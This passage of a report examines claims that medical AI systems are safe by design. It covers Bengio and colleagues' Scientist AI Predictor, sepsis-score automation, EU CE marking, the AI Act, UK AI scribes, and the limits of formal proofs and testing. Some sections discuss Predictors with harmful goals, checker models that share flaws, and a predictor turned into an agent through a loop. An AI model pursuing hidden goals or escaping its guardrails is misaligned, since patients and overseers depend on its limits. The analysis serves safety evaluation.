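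They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many errors in the same direction. In one example, the Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and the harm requires it to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

That figure is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the errors may share a cause, as with Polaris's checkers. If one Predictor in a million had a single flaw that made it misjudge all conversations of this kind, R would be at least about one in a million, far more than 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues reply that a broad flaw tends to raise the training error, which puts the Predictor in a different group. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because R is the largest share in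 *any* group, including those with high error.

Nobody can directly compute C or R in practice. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar training error. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but the search can't prove the claim even if it finds none. They also acknowledge that consequence invariance is hard to certify from behaviour alone. The claim about goals still lacks results that an outsider can check, but it is more substantive than most vendors' claims because it specifies an event, a mechanism, the assumptions and a test that it could fail.

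#### A predictor in a loop

A system can act even if the model in it only predicts. Someone could ask a Scientist AI which step is most likely to achieve a goal, carry out that step, report what happened and ask again. Bengio and colleagues themselves warn that this would turn the non-agentic AI into an agent. This works even if the model has no memory, because the person or software running the loop can include the whole history in each question.

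In reply, they propose using the Predictor as a guardrail on the loop, with security measures and laws to deter people from removing it. In the 2026 version, any agency is in the Scaffold's code, where auditors can inspect it. *AI Safety* (2026) endorses this division of labour but adds that the Predictor needs independent verification and operational controls around it. This is a reasonable way to build an agent, but the safety of the finished product then depends on the loop and its controls, and no longer on the absence of an agent.

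#### Predictions that change the outcome

A forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a patient has a 40% chance of deteriorating without treatment and a 10% chance with it, and staff treat anyone whose displayed risk is 30% or more. If the system displays 30% or more, treatment lowers the risk to 10%, and if it displays less, the patient goes untreated and the risk stays at 40%, so no number it displays can match the resulting risk.

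In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed making predictions for an imagined world in which the AI has no effect. Under that proposal, the system would display 40%, and the patient would get treatment. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues instead proposed that the Scaffold search for a number q that remains correct after q is released. If there isn't one, the Scaffold can use a number that comes as close as possible.

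In this example, that rule works badly because the most self-consistent forecast leaves the patient untreated. Among whole percentages, a forecast of 29% comes closest to the true risk that would follow from displaying it. Staff wouldn't treat the patient, so the true risk would be 40%, a difference of 11 percentage points. If the system displayed 30%, staff would treat the patient and the true risk would be 10%, a difference of 20 points. The design allows the Scaffold to use other criteria, including safety, as long as they are explicit and audited. For treatment decisions, it would be simpler to predict the risk with and without treatment and show both.

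#### People who follow the answer

An AI with no goals or tools can still do harm by giving wrong advice, because people may follow that advice, as the automation-bias experiments showed.

The proponents' best reply is that an honest system would at least show its uncertainty. The Predictor should give a probability instead of a confident sentence, the Explainer can show the reasoning, and the guardrail can withhold risky answers. This should help with some mistakes, but not when the training data lack the information needed to recognise a hazard. A reader in a hurry may also still treat "70% likely" as "yes".

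Withholding an answer isn't always safe in a hospital. Bengio and colleagues say their analysis assumes that withholding is the cautious choice, and that settings where withholding an answer is risky need separate analysis. Sepsis detection is one such setting, because staff may take the absence of a warning to mean that a patient is well.

#### Pressure to add agency

A system that starts as a safe non-agent may later become an agent. In the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that agents will outcompete AI tools that only inform people, because an agent doesn't have to wait for a person to approve each step and can learn more by choosing what data to collect and what experiments to run.

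Bengio and colleagues agree that competition favours more autonomous systems. They hope that if non-agentic AI can deliver many of the same benefits, governments will find it easier to agree on limits. They also reply that a non-agentic guardrail would be useful even in a world full of agents. This second reply seems stronger because it doesn't depend on non-agentic AI displacing agents. LawZero itself is moving in this direction and describes agentic extensions as part of its current research.

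Hospitals face a similar pressure whenever a patient has to wait for someone to read a screen. UpDoc, for example, has already moved from insulin instructions to an autonomous heart-failure agent. A vendor's statement that its product isn't an agent should therefore include a date and a version number.

### A sepsis score connected to an order set

An invented hospital buys a sepsis score that reads vital signs and laboratory results every 15 minutes and displays a number from 0 to 100. It can't write to the patient's record, so the vendor truthfully says that it isn't an agent and takes no actions. The hospital then connects the score to other software in four steps:

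1. Nurses see the number when they open the record.
2. A score above 60 sends a message to the doctor.
3. A score above 60 also opens an order set, a group of orders that staff can place together. It contains blood cultures, a lactate test, antibiotics and intravenous fluid. The doctor has to sign it.
4. To save time at night, the hospital lets the orders go through automatically unless someone cancels them within ten minutes.

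The vendor's software is the same at every step. By the last step, a score of 61 can start a drug without anyone looking at the patient. On the FDA's proposed scale of independence, the combined system would rank much higher than the display.

| | Score on a screen | Score connected to automatic orders |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | None, since staff decide what to do | High within its task, since it acts unless someone cancels |
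| Efficacy | Only through people who read it | Starts tests, drugs and fluid |
| Goal complexity | None | Low, since it follows a short protocol |
| Generality | One condition | One condition |
| Agent by the causal definition? | No | No, unless someone adjusts it in response to outcomes |

Suppose the hospital admits 10,000 patients a year and 400 of them develop sepsis. The score exceeds 60 for 80% of those patients and for 10% of the others, which makes 320 correct alarms and 960 false ones. When a doctor has to sign the orders, false alarms mostly waste time, but if doctors reject 70% of them, 288 patients without sepsis still get the treatment. If the orders go through automatically and nobody cancels them, all 960 get it, even though the score is just as accurate.

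The hospital might then add a rule that repeats the fluid after an hour if the score is still above 60. This creates a loop. A patient with heart failure may have a fast pulse and rapid breathing, which raise the score. The order set gives fluid, which can collect in the lungs and make the breathing worse. The score rises further, and the rule orders more fluid.

None of this software has goals, and the score doesn't adapt to the effects of the fluid, so even the combined system isn't an agent by the causal definition. It still carries out a series of harmful actions. Knowing that the system isn't an agent would not have protected this patient, but a list of what happens after a score of 61 might have.

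### Five things a hospital can observe

Five checks test what the installed system does, so no one has to decide whether the model has goals. They apply to every system from the vendor's software to the last one that receives its output.

| Check | What to do | What would contradict "takes no actions" or "is not an agent" |
|---|---|---|
| Write permissions | List what the product's account can change, and every system that reads its output | It can place orders or send messages, or another system does so in response |
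| Memory between sessions | Enter an unusual fact in one session and see whether it affects the next | Earlier sessions influence later ones |
| Ability to start tasks | Leave a test copy running with new data but no user, and record its outgoing requests | It messages someone, opens an order or begins a task |
| Feedback from outcomes | Have the vendor list what it uses to retrain or adjust the product | Rewards depend on whether staff accepted the advice or on what happened next |
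| No human response | Trigger an alert in the test copy and ignore it | An action goes ahead when the time runs out |

A product can fail a check without being dangerous. Memory can save patients from having to report an allergy again, and a product that can start tasks may detect an emergency overnight. But the vendor then has to explain what limits those abilities, not just say that the product isn't an agent.

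Memory can also be stored outside the product. If the AI writes a summary into the patient's record today and reads it tomorrow, the record serves as its memory, even if the vendor deletes every session. A tester should place a false statement in an AI-written note in a test patient's record and check whether it appears in later answers.

Questions about feedback need the most care, because learning from outcomes isn't always a problem. In LawZero's design, a later version of the Predictor may learn from new observations, including the effects of earlier predictions, as long as training doesn't reward it for causing them. A sepsis score should likewise learn which patients became ill, but the data have to show who received treatment. In the earlier example, patients with a displayed risk of 40% get treatment, and only 10% of them deteriorate. A vendor that ignored the treatment might wrongly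 lower the score to 10%, and staff would stop treating those patients.

The test in which no one responds to an alert is the easiest of the five to run and may be the most informative. The hospital should run it when people are likely to miss alerts, such as during a night shift or a change of staff, and on every system that receives the output. It should also check whether ignored alerts simply disappear. If they do, the software has taken no action, but a patient with sepsis may go untreated until someone happens to open the record.

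## The CE mark: what a conformity assessment checks

A hospital can look for write permissions or hidden memory only once it has a copy of the product. In Europe, an outside organisation may have examined the product before then. To sell a medical device in the European Union, a company must complete a conformity assessment, which shows that the device meets the legal requirements, and put the CE mark on it. The mark is the company's own declaration that the device complies. For all but the lowest-risk devices, the company also needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a European state has designated to assess devices.

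The CE mark supports a vendor's claim that a system is safe by architecture only if the notified body examined that claim. Whether it did depends on what happens at each step of the assessment.

Prof. Valmed, a chatbot for health professionals, is a useful example. It uses a language model to search a database of validated medical sources and gives answers with references, according to heise online's *Clinical co-pilot receives first approval for Class IIb medical device*. The German engineering association VDE (2025) announced in April that a notified body had certified Prof. Valmed in class IIb, the second highest of four risk classes. VDE had worked with the company on the approval, so it isn't a neutral source.

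VDE calls Prof. Valmed the first AI tool for clinical decision support in class IIb, which may be too broad because some AI products that read medical images already had class IIb certificates. Heise online's narrower claim, that it is the first class IIb medical language AI, is easier to accept. It also fits with Tandem Health's *Tandems Coding Assistant is now MDR Class IIa certified*, in which the company calls its product only the second based on a language model to get a class II certificate. But EU authorities don't publish a list of language-model devices, so claims to be first depend on what companies and journalists know.

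### The maker's description and the risk class

The assessment starts from the product's intended purpose, which covers its function, users and patients. The intended purpose helps determine the risk class, according to a Commission proposal on the Council of the EU's website.

Under Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It moves up to class IIb if those decisions may cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and to class III if they may cause death or irreversible harm. Most other software is in class I.

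Many treatment decisions could kill a patient if they went badly enough, so a literal reading of Rule 11 would put much decision-support software in class III. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), in which national authorities agree on guidance, interprets the rule less strictly. Its guidance, MDCG 2019-11, includes a grid in which the class also depends on how much the software contributes to the decision.

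| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives the clinician's management | Software only informs management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Not serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

Under this grid, software that diagnoses a heart attack is in class III, but software that guides a doctor towards the diagnosis is in class IIb. Claiming that a clinician makes the decision can therefore lower a product's class in Europe, and in the United States it can take the product out of device law. The grid does not factor in how often clinicians catch the software's mistakes.

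The class doesn't depend on the mechanism either. A list of fixed rules and a language model belong in the same class if they inform the same decisions about the same patients. A class IIb certificate means that a product's mistakes could do more harm than those of a class IIa product, not that the product is safer. Its maker also had to meet somewhat stricter requirements.

### Where an outsider examines the architecture

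The company next compiles the technical documentation, which contains a description of the design, a risk analysis, and the tests meant to show that the product meets the MDR's safety requirements. One of these requirements is that the design should ensure "repeatability", which is a problem for a language model that may give different answers to the same question.

The notified body reads this file, so this is the main step at which an outsider examines an architecture claim. But it does so only if the company relies on the claim to control a risk. Suppose the risk analysis of a tool like Prof. Valmed lists invented references as a hazard, and the control is ordinary code that takes every reference from the database. The company then needs evidence that the code works. If the claim appears only on the company's website, it may never enter the file. (The MDR also forbids misleading claims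 about safety in advertising, but national authorities enforce that, usually after customers have seen the advertisement.)

SAP's *Empower healthcare professionals with trusted AI-supported clinical decision-making*, a sales page for Prof. Valmed, promises "validated medical knowledge". Validating the sources is different from validating the answers, and which errors this kind of architecture can rule out depends on which of the two is validated.

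| What could go wrong | Does a database of validated sources prevent it? | Where a notified body would look |
|---|---|---|
| The answer cites a document that doesn't exist | Yes, if code takes every reference from the database | Design documents and software tests |
| The answer misstates the document it cites | No | Test results on realistic questions |
| The document is out of date | Only if someone keeps the database current | Audit of the quality system |
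| Nothing in the database is relevant, but the model answers anyway | Only if the software blocks such answers | Tests with unanswerable questions |
| The doctor leaves out that the patient has kidney failure | No | Usability tests and clinical evaluation |

The first row contains a substantive claim that a tester could try to refute in an afternoon. The second is probably more dangerous, because a real reference makes a wrong answer look trustworthy.

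If the notified body isn't satisfied, it can demand more evidence or further tests. The MDR also requires it to carry out adequate physical or laboratory tests, or to request them from the maker. That wording suits hip implants better than chatbots, and for software the reviewers probably rely mostly on the maker's own test reports. Their own tests would be most useful for checking claims about fixed code. If they asked a chatbot 50 questions and found no wrong answers, its true error rate could still be as high as about 6%, by the 3/n rule from the Pieces case.

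A notified body may not read the file for every product. In class IIb, it must assess the documentation of at least one representative device from each group of similar devices. It must therefore assess the file if a company has only one product, but a company with five similar products may have one whose file no outsider has read yet.

### Audit, clinical evidence and surveillance

The notified body also audits the company's quality system, which covers its procedures for designing products, choosing suppliers, handling complaints and making changes. For a language-model product, the change procedure may be the most important, because it determines what happens when the supplier replaces the model. The company must report plans for substantial changes, but it makes the first judgement about which changes are substantial, as UpDoc does in the United States.

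In the clinical evaluation, the company has to show that the product works for its intended purpose and that the benefits outweigh the risks. For software, it must show that the output relates to the patient's condition, that the software produces it accurately, and that it is useful to the intended users. The company can use published studies and data on equivalent products, so a class IIb chatbot may get its certificate without a clinical trial. An evaluation with real clinicians would be the best way to find out whether they notice wrong answers.

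If all of this is satisfactory, the notified body issues a certificate valid for up to five years. The company can then put the CE mark on the product, followed by the notified body's four-digit number. Hospitals can quickly check for this number, since a CE mark without one normally means that no notified body was involved.

After certification, the notified body must audit the company at least once a year and make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. The company must report serious incidents to the authorities, but, like Hippocratic AI, it can report only the ones it hears about. For class IIb devices, it must also update its safety report every year.

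The public sees very little of this assessment. EUDAMED, the EU's device database, is meant to show the maker, the product, its risk class, and the certificate. The MDR requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance for implants and class III devices, but not for class IIb software. The FDA's website describes UpDoc's 20% dose limit, but a European hospital has to ask the maker of a comparable product for such details. It should ask for the parts of the risk analysis and test reports that deal with the claim, and for the version that the notified body assessed.

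SAP's page also lists a connection that lets other healthcare software use Prof. Valmed. But a certificate covers a product only for its intended purpose. If a hospital used the answers to start orders automatically, as in the sepsis example, the assessment of a chatbot for professionals would provide little evidence about whether the resulting system is safe.

### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, applies to such products in addition to the MDR. Under the Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device that needs a notified body, or a safety component of such a device. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a political agreement in May 2026 settled whether AI devices fall under these rules. A class IIb chatbot is therefore high-risk, but a self-declared class I product is not high-risk by this route.

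Some of the requirements for high-risk systems concern architecture directly. In the amended text, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces with the changes marked, the maker has to:

- describe the system's architecture, including how its software components feed into each other
- explain the main design choices and the assumptions behind them
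- design the system so that the people overseeing it can stay aware of automation bias
- state its accuracy, and how the maker measured it, in the instructions for use
- have the system keep automatic logs

The second item nearly requires an answer to the question about assumptions that any architecture claim raises. The fourth would give hospitals a number they often have to ask for today.

The Act also gives notified bodies stronger powers to test. They can get full access to the training and test data where they need it. If the maker's tests don't satisfy them, they must run adequate tests themselves. As a last resort, they can get access to the trained model, including its parameters.

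If another company supplies the language model, the Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will provide. This obligation is stronger than the voluntary master file the FDA has suggested, though the supplier of a popular model will have more bargaining power than a small medical company. The exemption for free and open-source components doesn't cover general-purpose AI models, so it won't excuse most suppliers of language models.

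In June 2025, the MDCG and the European Artificial Intelligence Board published MDCG 2025-6, which explains how to combine the MDR and the AI Act. The maker keeps one technical file and one quality system, and adds AI-specific risks, such as unrepresentative training data, to its existing risk analysis. One notified body can then check both sets of requirements in one assessment. High-risk status under the AI Act doesn't raise the product's class under the MDR. A change doesn't require a new AI Act assessment if the maker planned it and the notified body has already assessed the plan. UpDoc's change plan works in a similar way.

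### The delay until 2028

None of these requirements apply to devices yet. MDCG 2025-6 gives a start date of August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it by a year. Lawmakers cited late technical standards and delays in setting up authorities.

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Commission guidelines on reducing the burden for products that also fall under other laws |
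| 2 August 2027 | Commission rules specifying which overlapping AI Act duties it will limit |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for device notified bodies that assess AI to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements start to apply to medical devices |

The rules due on 2 August 2027 may limit a duty only where device law already provides equivalent or better protection. This could spare companies from writing the same document twice. But the duties the Commission may limit include those on documentation, human oversight and agreements with model suppliers, so the details of the rules will matter for architecture claims.

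Most of the standards haven't been published yet. A company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has officially recognised, is legally presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports one published standard for high-risk systems, which covers the maker's quality system. Notified bodies therefore don't yet have a harmonised standard for deciding whether, for example, a chatbot is accurate enough.

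Products already on the market can also stay outside the new requirements. If a company lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the start date, it can keep selling the same type and model without further certification, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A chatbot certified in 2025 could still be on sale in 2030 even if no notified body has assessed it under the AI Act. Replacing its language model might count as a significant change, which gives the company a reason to keep an old model or to argue that the new one changes little. The CE mark looks the same either way, so a hospital that wants the AI Act's protections should ask whether the version it is buying has been assessed under the Act.

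### The dispute over which law should apply

In December 2025, the Commission proposed changing the arrangement again, through a revision of the MDR that would move medical devices from Section A to Section B of an annex to the AI Act. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly only to products in Section A, so they would no longer apply directly to medical devices. St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices*, describe this move as central to the reforms for AI devices.

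Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* explains that, in practice, devices would go through a single assessment under device law, and that the Commission would have to write AI requirements into that law, taking into account those in the AI Act.

MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026), a statement by the industry's trade association, argues for this kind of single pathway. Companies would follow one set of rules, and notified bodies that already understand medical devices would apply them. Opponents expect weaker rules. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) warned in March that devices would keep the label "high-risk" but "no longer be subject to meaningful high-risk obligations".

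The disagreement is largely about what would replace the AI Act's requirements. The Digital Omnibus moved machinery to Section B, but it also required the Commission to add matching AI requirements to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. If the device revision were equally firm about content and deadline, patients might lose little. "Taking into account" is a weaker instruction and wouldn't guarantee that notified bodies kept the right to inspect a model or read its design assumptions.

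Machinery got an exemption in the Digital Omnibus negotiations but devices didn't, so devices remain in Section A. MedTech Europe said this wasn't the outcome it had sought. The MDR revision is still open. Parliament's public health committee has approved it (RAPS, *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*), and Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that Parliament would vote in December. Parliament and the national governments still have to agree on a text.

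The revision would also relax classification rules for certain devices and end fixed five-year recertification, according to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. If a decision-support product dropped to class I, it would no longer need a notified body to read its file, and it would no longer be high-risk under the current wording of the AI Act.

### Certificates for companies and certificates for products

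Vendors often list several certificates together, though they cover different things. Tandem Health, for example, mentions its ISO 13485 and ISO 27001 certificates in the same sentence as its CE mark.

| Certificate | What the auditor examines | What it shows about a particular product |
|---|---|---|
| MDR certificate, class IIb | The maker's quality system and the technical file of at least a representative device | That a notified body accepted the evidence for its intended purpose |
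| ISO 13485 | The company's quality system for medical devices | That the company has procedures for developing and maintaining it |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How the company manages its AI, including risks and responsibilities | Little, and the certificate may not even cover the team that built it |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | How the company manages information security | Little about whether its answers are right |

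ISO 13485 and the two ISO/IEC standards are management-system standards, which set requirements for how a company works. An auditor checks whether the company meets them. Good procedures make a good product more likely, but none of these standards sets a maximum error rate for a medical chatbot. A company could hold all three certificates and still sell a chatbot that gives a wrong dose in 1 answer out of 20. A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 therefore isn't evidence for an architecture claim, even if the vendor puts it under the heading "Safe AI".

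The MDR certificate for a class IIb product is often called an "EU quality management system certificate", although the notified body has also reviewed technical documentation. To distinguish it from a certificate that covers only a quality management system, a hospital can look for a reference to Regulation (EU) 2017/745 and for the product's name or group, class and intended purpose.

### Who pays the notified body?

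A manufacturer chooses its notified body and pays the fees. A notified body that gains a reputation for refusing certificates might lose customers to a more lenient one. Companies also pay fees to the FDA, but they can't choose a different regulator for the US market.

This system failed badly in the case of the breast-implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which filled implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel and sold them to women around the world. PIP's notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, visited the factory several times, but it announced the visits in advance, and PIP hid the industrial silicone from the inspectors.

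Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her PIP implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine the devices themselves or look through the maker's business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, they had to take all the steps needed to fulfil their obligations. The court let national law determine when a notified body must compensate patients.

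The ruling concerned the directive that came before the MDR. The MDR now requires unannounced visits, during which the notified body normally has to test a sample of devices. This closes part of the gap for implants. Software is harder to check, because a company can change it for every customer overnight without shipping anything. An unannounced visit every five years will catch very few of those changes unless the inspectors compare the version in use at hospitals with the one they assessed.

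Notified bodies have good answers to some of the criticism. PIP deceived both its customers and TÜV Rheinland, and an audit of documents isn't a criminal investigation. National authorities supervise notified bodies and can withdraw their designation, which would hurt them far more than losing one customer. Experts from the Commission and other countries help assess them before designation. The MDR forbids them to advise the companies they assess or to tie assessors' pay to the results. A manufacturer that one notified body has turned down must disclose this when it applies to another.

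Testing organisations also argue that the reforms would weaken their checks. TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*, a statement by a German association of these organisations, welcomes parts of the national governments' position on the MDR revision but warns of fewer independent checks and lower safety requirements for AI. Instead of lower requirements for everyone, it proposes lighter inspections and lower costs for manufacturers with a proven record of quality. The association's members have an interest in keeping inspections because they earn money from them, but the warning could still be right, particularly for products that change as often as language models do.

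Class I products usually don't involve a notified body. The maker assesses its own product, signs the declaration of conformity and puts on the CE mark. The maker must still have a technical file, which an authority can ask to see, but normally nobody outside the company reads it before the product goes on sale.

### British AI scribes and the limits of intent

The United Kingdom has its own device regulations, which also start from the maker's intended purpose. Its regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), runs the AI Airlock, a programme to find out where such rules fit AI products badly. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* describes a February 2026 discussion among regulators, clinicians, companies and others about products based on language models.

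As background, the document says of large language models (LLMs) that "the manufacturer's intent does not always determine the LLM's output", especially without suitable guardrails. This isn't an experimental finding, and the document isn't official MHRA policy, but it identifies a weakness in any system that regulates a product by its declared purpose. A company can sincerely intend its chatbot to give only wellness advice, and the chatbot may still tell someone that they have diabetes.

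One product the participants discussed was an AI health coach that Numan, a digital healthcare provider, markets as a wellness tool. Numan planned to have the coach explain customers' blood test results. Participants thought the coach might become a medical device once it interpreted a person's own medical data or claimed to help manage a disease.

They were also inclined to treat "You have this disease" as medical advice, but not "You may have this disease". However, a company could easily instruct a model to write "may", and a frightened patient might respond to both sentences the same way. The participants seem to have recognised this problem, because they called simple disclaimers insufficient and felt that a product's status should ultimately depend on what it does and the risks it poses. The FDA's discussion paper takes a similar view of disclaimers.

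The other product, TORTUS, is an AI scribe that transcribes consultations and turns them into clinical notes and letters. Its maker has self-declared it as a class I device. The argument for regulating scribes lightly depends on doctors checking the notes, and participants described a "reliance bias paradox", in which an accurate scribe leads doctors to stop checking. They also said that a low error rate can still affect many patients when a system produces millions of summaries, as Pieces has.

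NHS England, which runs the health service in England, had already found that hospitals and GP practices were using scribes that didn't meet its requirements. Its April 2025 guidance said that scribes which use generative AI to summarise consultations were likely to count as medical devices and needed at least class I status. In June 2025, it told NHS organisations that non-compliant products were in wide use and warned of risks to patient safety and data protection. Enforcing the class I minimum means the authorities can hold a manufacturer responsible and ask for its file on the product. It doesn't mean anyone has checked the scribe's notes, because a company can give its own product class I status.

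Participants in the MHRA workshop worried that companies would use self-certification as a mark of quality. They wanted the regulator to explain that a device's class is neither a "quality stamp" nor a guarantee of safety. They also suggested that a company whose product isn't a medical device could publish a "Disqualification Statement" explaining why it isn't one and how the company keeps it from taking on medical functions. The MHRA wouldn't enforce these statements, but a hospital could ask for one and then try to get the product to do what the statement rules out.

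## The evidence an architectural guarantee needs

The seven cases involve different kinds of claims, and the public can see different amounts of evidence for each.

| Case | What the claim rules out | Mechanism | Main assumption | Evidence the public can see | Evidence missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDoc | Insulin doses outside the clinician's plan | Fixed dosing rules, separate from the conversation | The software records correctly what the patient said | FDA summaries and the plan for future changes | How often the conversation software records a wrong number |
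| Pieces | More than 1 severe hallucination per 100,000 | A second model flags summaries and physicians correct them | The reviewers notice severe errors | The advertised rate and the Texas settlement | The definition of "severe", the sample and the miss rate |
| Doctronic | New drugs, changed doses and unlisted drugs | A drug list and record checks outside the chatbot | The pharmacy record is current | The agreement with Utah, agreement rates, and an outside test of the public chatbot | The list of permitted calls and tests of the prescribing interface |
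| Polaris | Wrong advice that reaches patients because the main model fails | Other models check the main one | The checkers don't share its errors | The company's own test results | An outsider's comparison with and without checkers, on the same cases |
| US device law | Clinicians relying primarily on the AI | The clinician can review the basis for the advice | The clinician has time and notices errors | The law, FDA guidance and general experiments | The share of a given product's errors that clinicians catch |
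| Scientist AI | A model with harmful goals of its own | Training that ignores the effects of its answers | Dangerous versions are rare, and training doesn't favour them | A published design and theorem | A finished system to test |
| CE mark | No specific error, only sale without the required assessment | A notified body reviews the file and audits the maker | The vendor's claim is in the file | The certificate and risk class | The risk analysis and test reports |

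Outsiders can more fully verify claims about what a system has permission to do than claims about what a model will say. The best evidence comes from products with both kinds of claim, such as Polaris. Its main model can't reveal health records that aren't in its prompt, and someone with the code could confirm when the records are added. They couldn't confirm by reading the code that the model's advice about ibuprofen is right.

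A tester can check every output a medical AI system could produce only if there are few enough of them. Suppose prescribing software lets a model request only a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal of an existing prescription. For a patient with five prescriptions, the model can make 15 valid requests. A tester can try them all, along with a long list of forbidden ones. But a 20-word message built from 10,000 common words has 10^80 possible versions. Most are nonsense, but there are still too many sensible ones for anyone to read.

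The pattern concerns what outsiders could verify, whether or not they have done so. For example, the public has far more data on Polaris's errors than on Doctronic's prescribing interface, although Doctronic's claim would be easier to verify. Two cases don't fit the pattern, because Scientist AI's claim is about the effects of training and the US exclusion depends on what clinicians do. A claim that is easy to verify may also cover little of the danger, since limiting what a system is permitted to do doesn't prevent omissions.

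### Matching the evidence to the claim

| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence that fits |
|---|---|---|
| The system can't act | "The chatbot cannot send an order" | Inspection of permissions and code, plus forbidden requests sent directly to the interface |
| A component always has some property | "The calculated dose never exceeds the maximum" | A formal proof, with its assumptions |
| Errors are rare | "Fewer than 1 summary in 1,000 has a severe error" | A statistical test on a random sample, with a definition and a margin of error |
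| People catch the errors | "A clinician reviews every recommendation" | A user study that plants errors and has staff work at their normal speed |

Vendors can easily offer good evidence for the wrong claim. A chatbot with a high accuracy score may still be able to send an order, and a list of its permissions doesn't show that its summaries are accurate.

Software can also make weak evidence look strong. An AI agent may ask a second language model to assess a risk, and the software may then label the answer "tool result", the same label it would give a database reading. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) argues that passing an answer through a tool doesn't make it more credible. Under the paper's proposal, software could treat database queries, sensor readings and fixed calculations based on them as observations, but never the output of a language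 model.

This position paper reports no experiments, and it seems too strict about models that check other models. If a vendor has measured how many errors a checker catches, that measurement makes the checker's approval some evidence that an answer is right. A label such as "dose verified" in a log isn't evidence by itself, so an auditor who finds one should ask what verified the dose.

### What a formal proof covers

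A formal proof shows mathematically that a program or design has a stated property for every input its description allows. Suppose the last step of an insulin calculator is

dose = min(M, x),

where x is the dose from the rule and M is the clinician's maximum. The smaller of two numbers is never larger than either of them, so the dose can't exceed M, whatever x is. Proofs about real code are much longer, but they have the same advantage. A billion tests would cover a billion values of x, while the proof covers all of them, including any value that results from a language model's mistake.

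The proof doesn't show that M belongs to this patient, that both numbers are in the same units, or that the patient receives the number the code calculated. A hospital has to check those assumptions in other ways.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that engineers can prove that a design has a certain property, or that the finished program is consistent with its formal specification. Proofs can contain mistakes, though Littlewood and Strigini expected better techniques to reduce them. They considered it a more fundamental problem that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, not to the product in the real world.

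In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no such problem. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they report that the tools have improved but complain that nobody collects data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

For medical chatbots, the main obstacle to a proof is often the specification. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a review of 262 papers on validating AI agents and similar systems, points out that goals such as "escalate appropriately" are incomplete and depend on context. Nobody can prove that a chatbot escalates appropriately without first defining what that means for every patient. A vendor could still prove a narrower claim, for example that the software can't send a prescription without a physician's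 approval once it has marked the case for escalation.

### Why testing can't establish very low failure rates

Supporting a claimed error rate of 1 in N takes about 3N cases without an error, as in the Pieces case. For the most critical systems, testing that much is impossible. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) considers a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, a level typical of aircraft controls. At that rate, one copy would run for about 1.1 million years on average before failing, and testers running 10,000 copies at once would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

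Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the software less. In one system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time increased almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated average time to the next failure increased less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a worse fault than the one it fixes.

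A good safety record is weaker evidence than it sounds for the same reason. If someone starts with no other information and sees a system run for time t₀ without failing, Littlewood and Strigini's formula for the chance that it will run for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If nothing else is known about a product that has run for a year without a failure, its chance of another such year is 50%, and its chance of nine more is 10%. A vendor's record with earlier products is also limited evidence. If its last ten products all met their safety targets, the same approach gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of doing so. Someone who knows more about the product can start from a more favourable assumption, but their confidence then comes largely from that knowledge.

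Testing works much better for some medical software than for aircraft. Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the one-in-a-billion target falls to 1.3 years on one computer. An insulin rule that runs once a day could qualify, and engineers could split the tests across many computers.

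The testers also need to know the right answer to each test. A second program can calculate the answer for a dosing rule, although both programs may be based on the same misreading of the guideline. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini noted that as cheap computing makes long tests possible, more of the doubt is about the equipment that runs and marks them. Faster computers help much less with testing a chatbot's advice, because a clinician may have to judge each answer.

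#### What a structural argument adds

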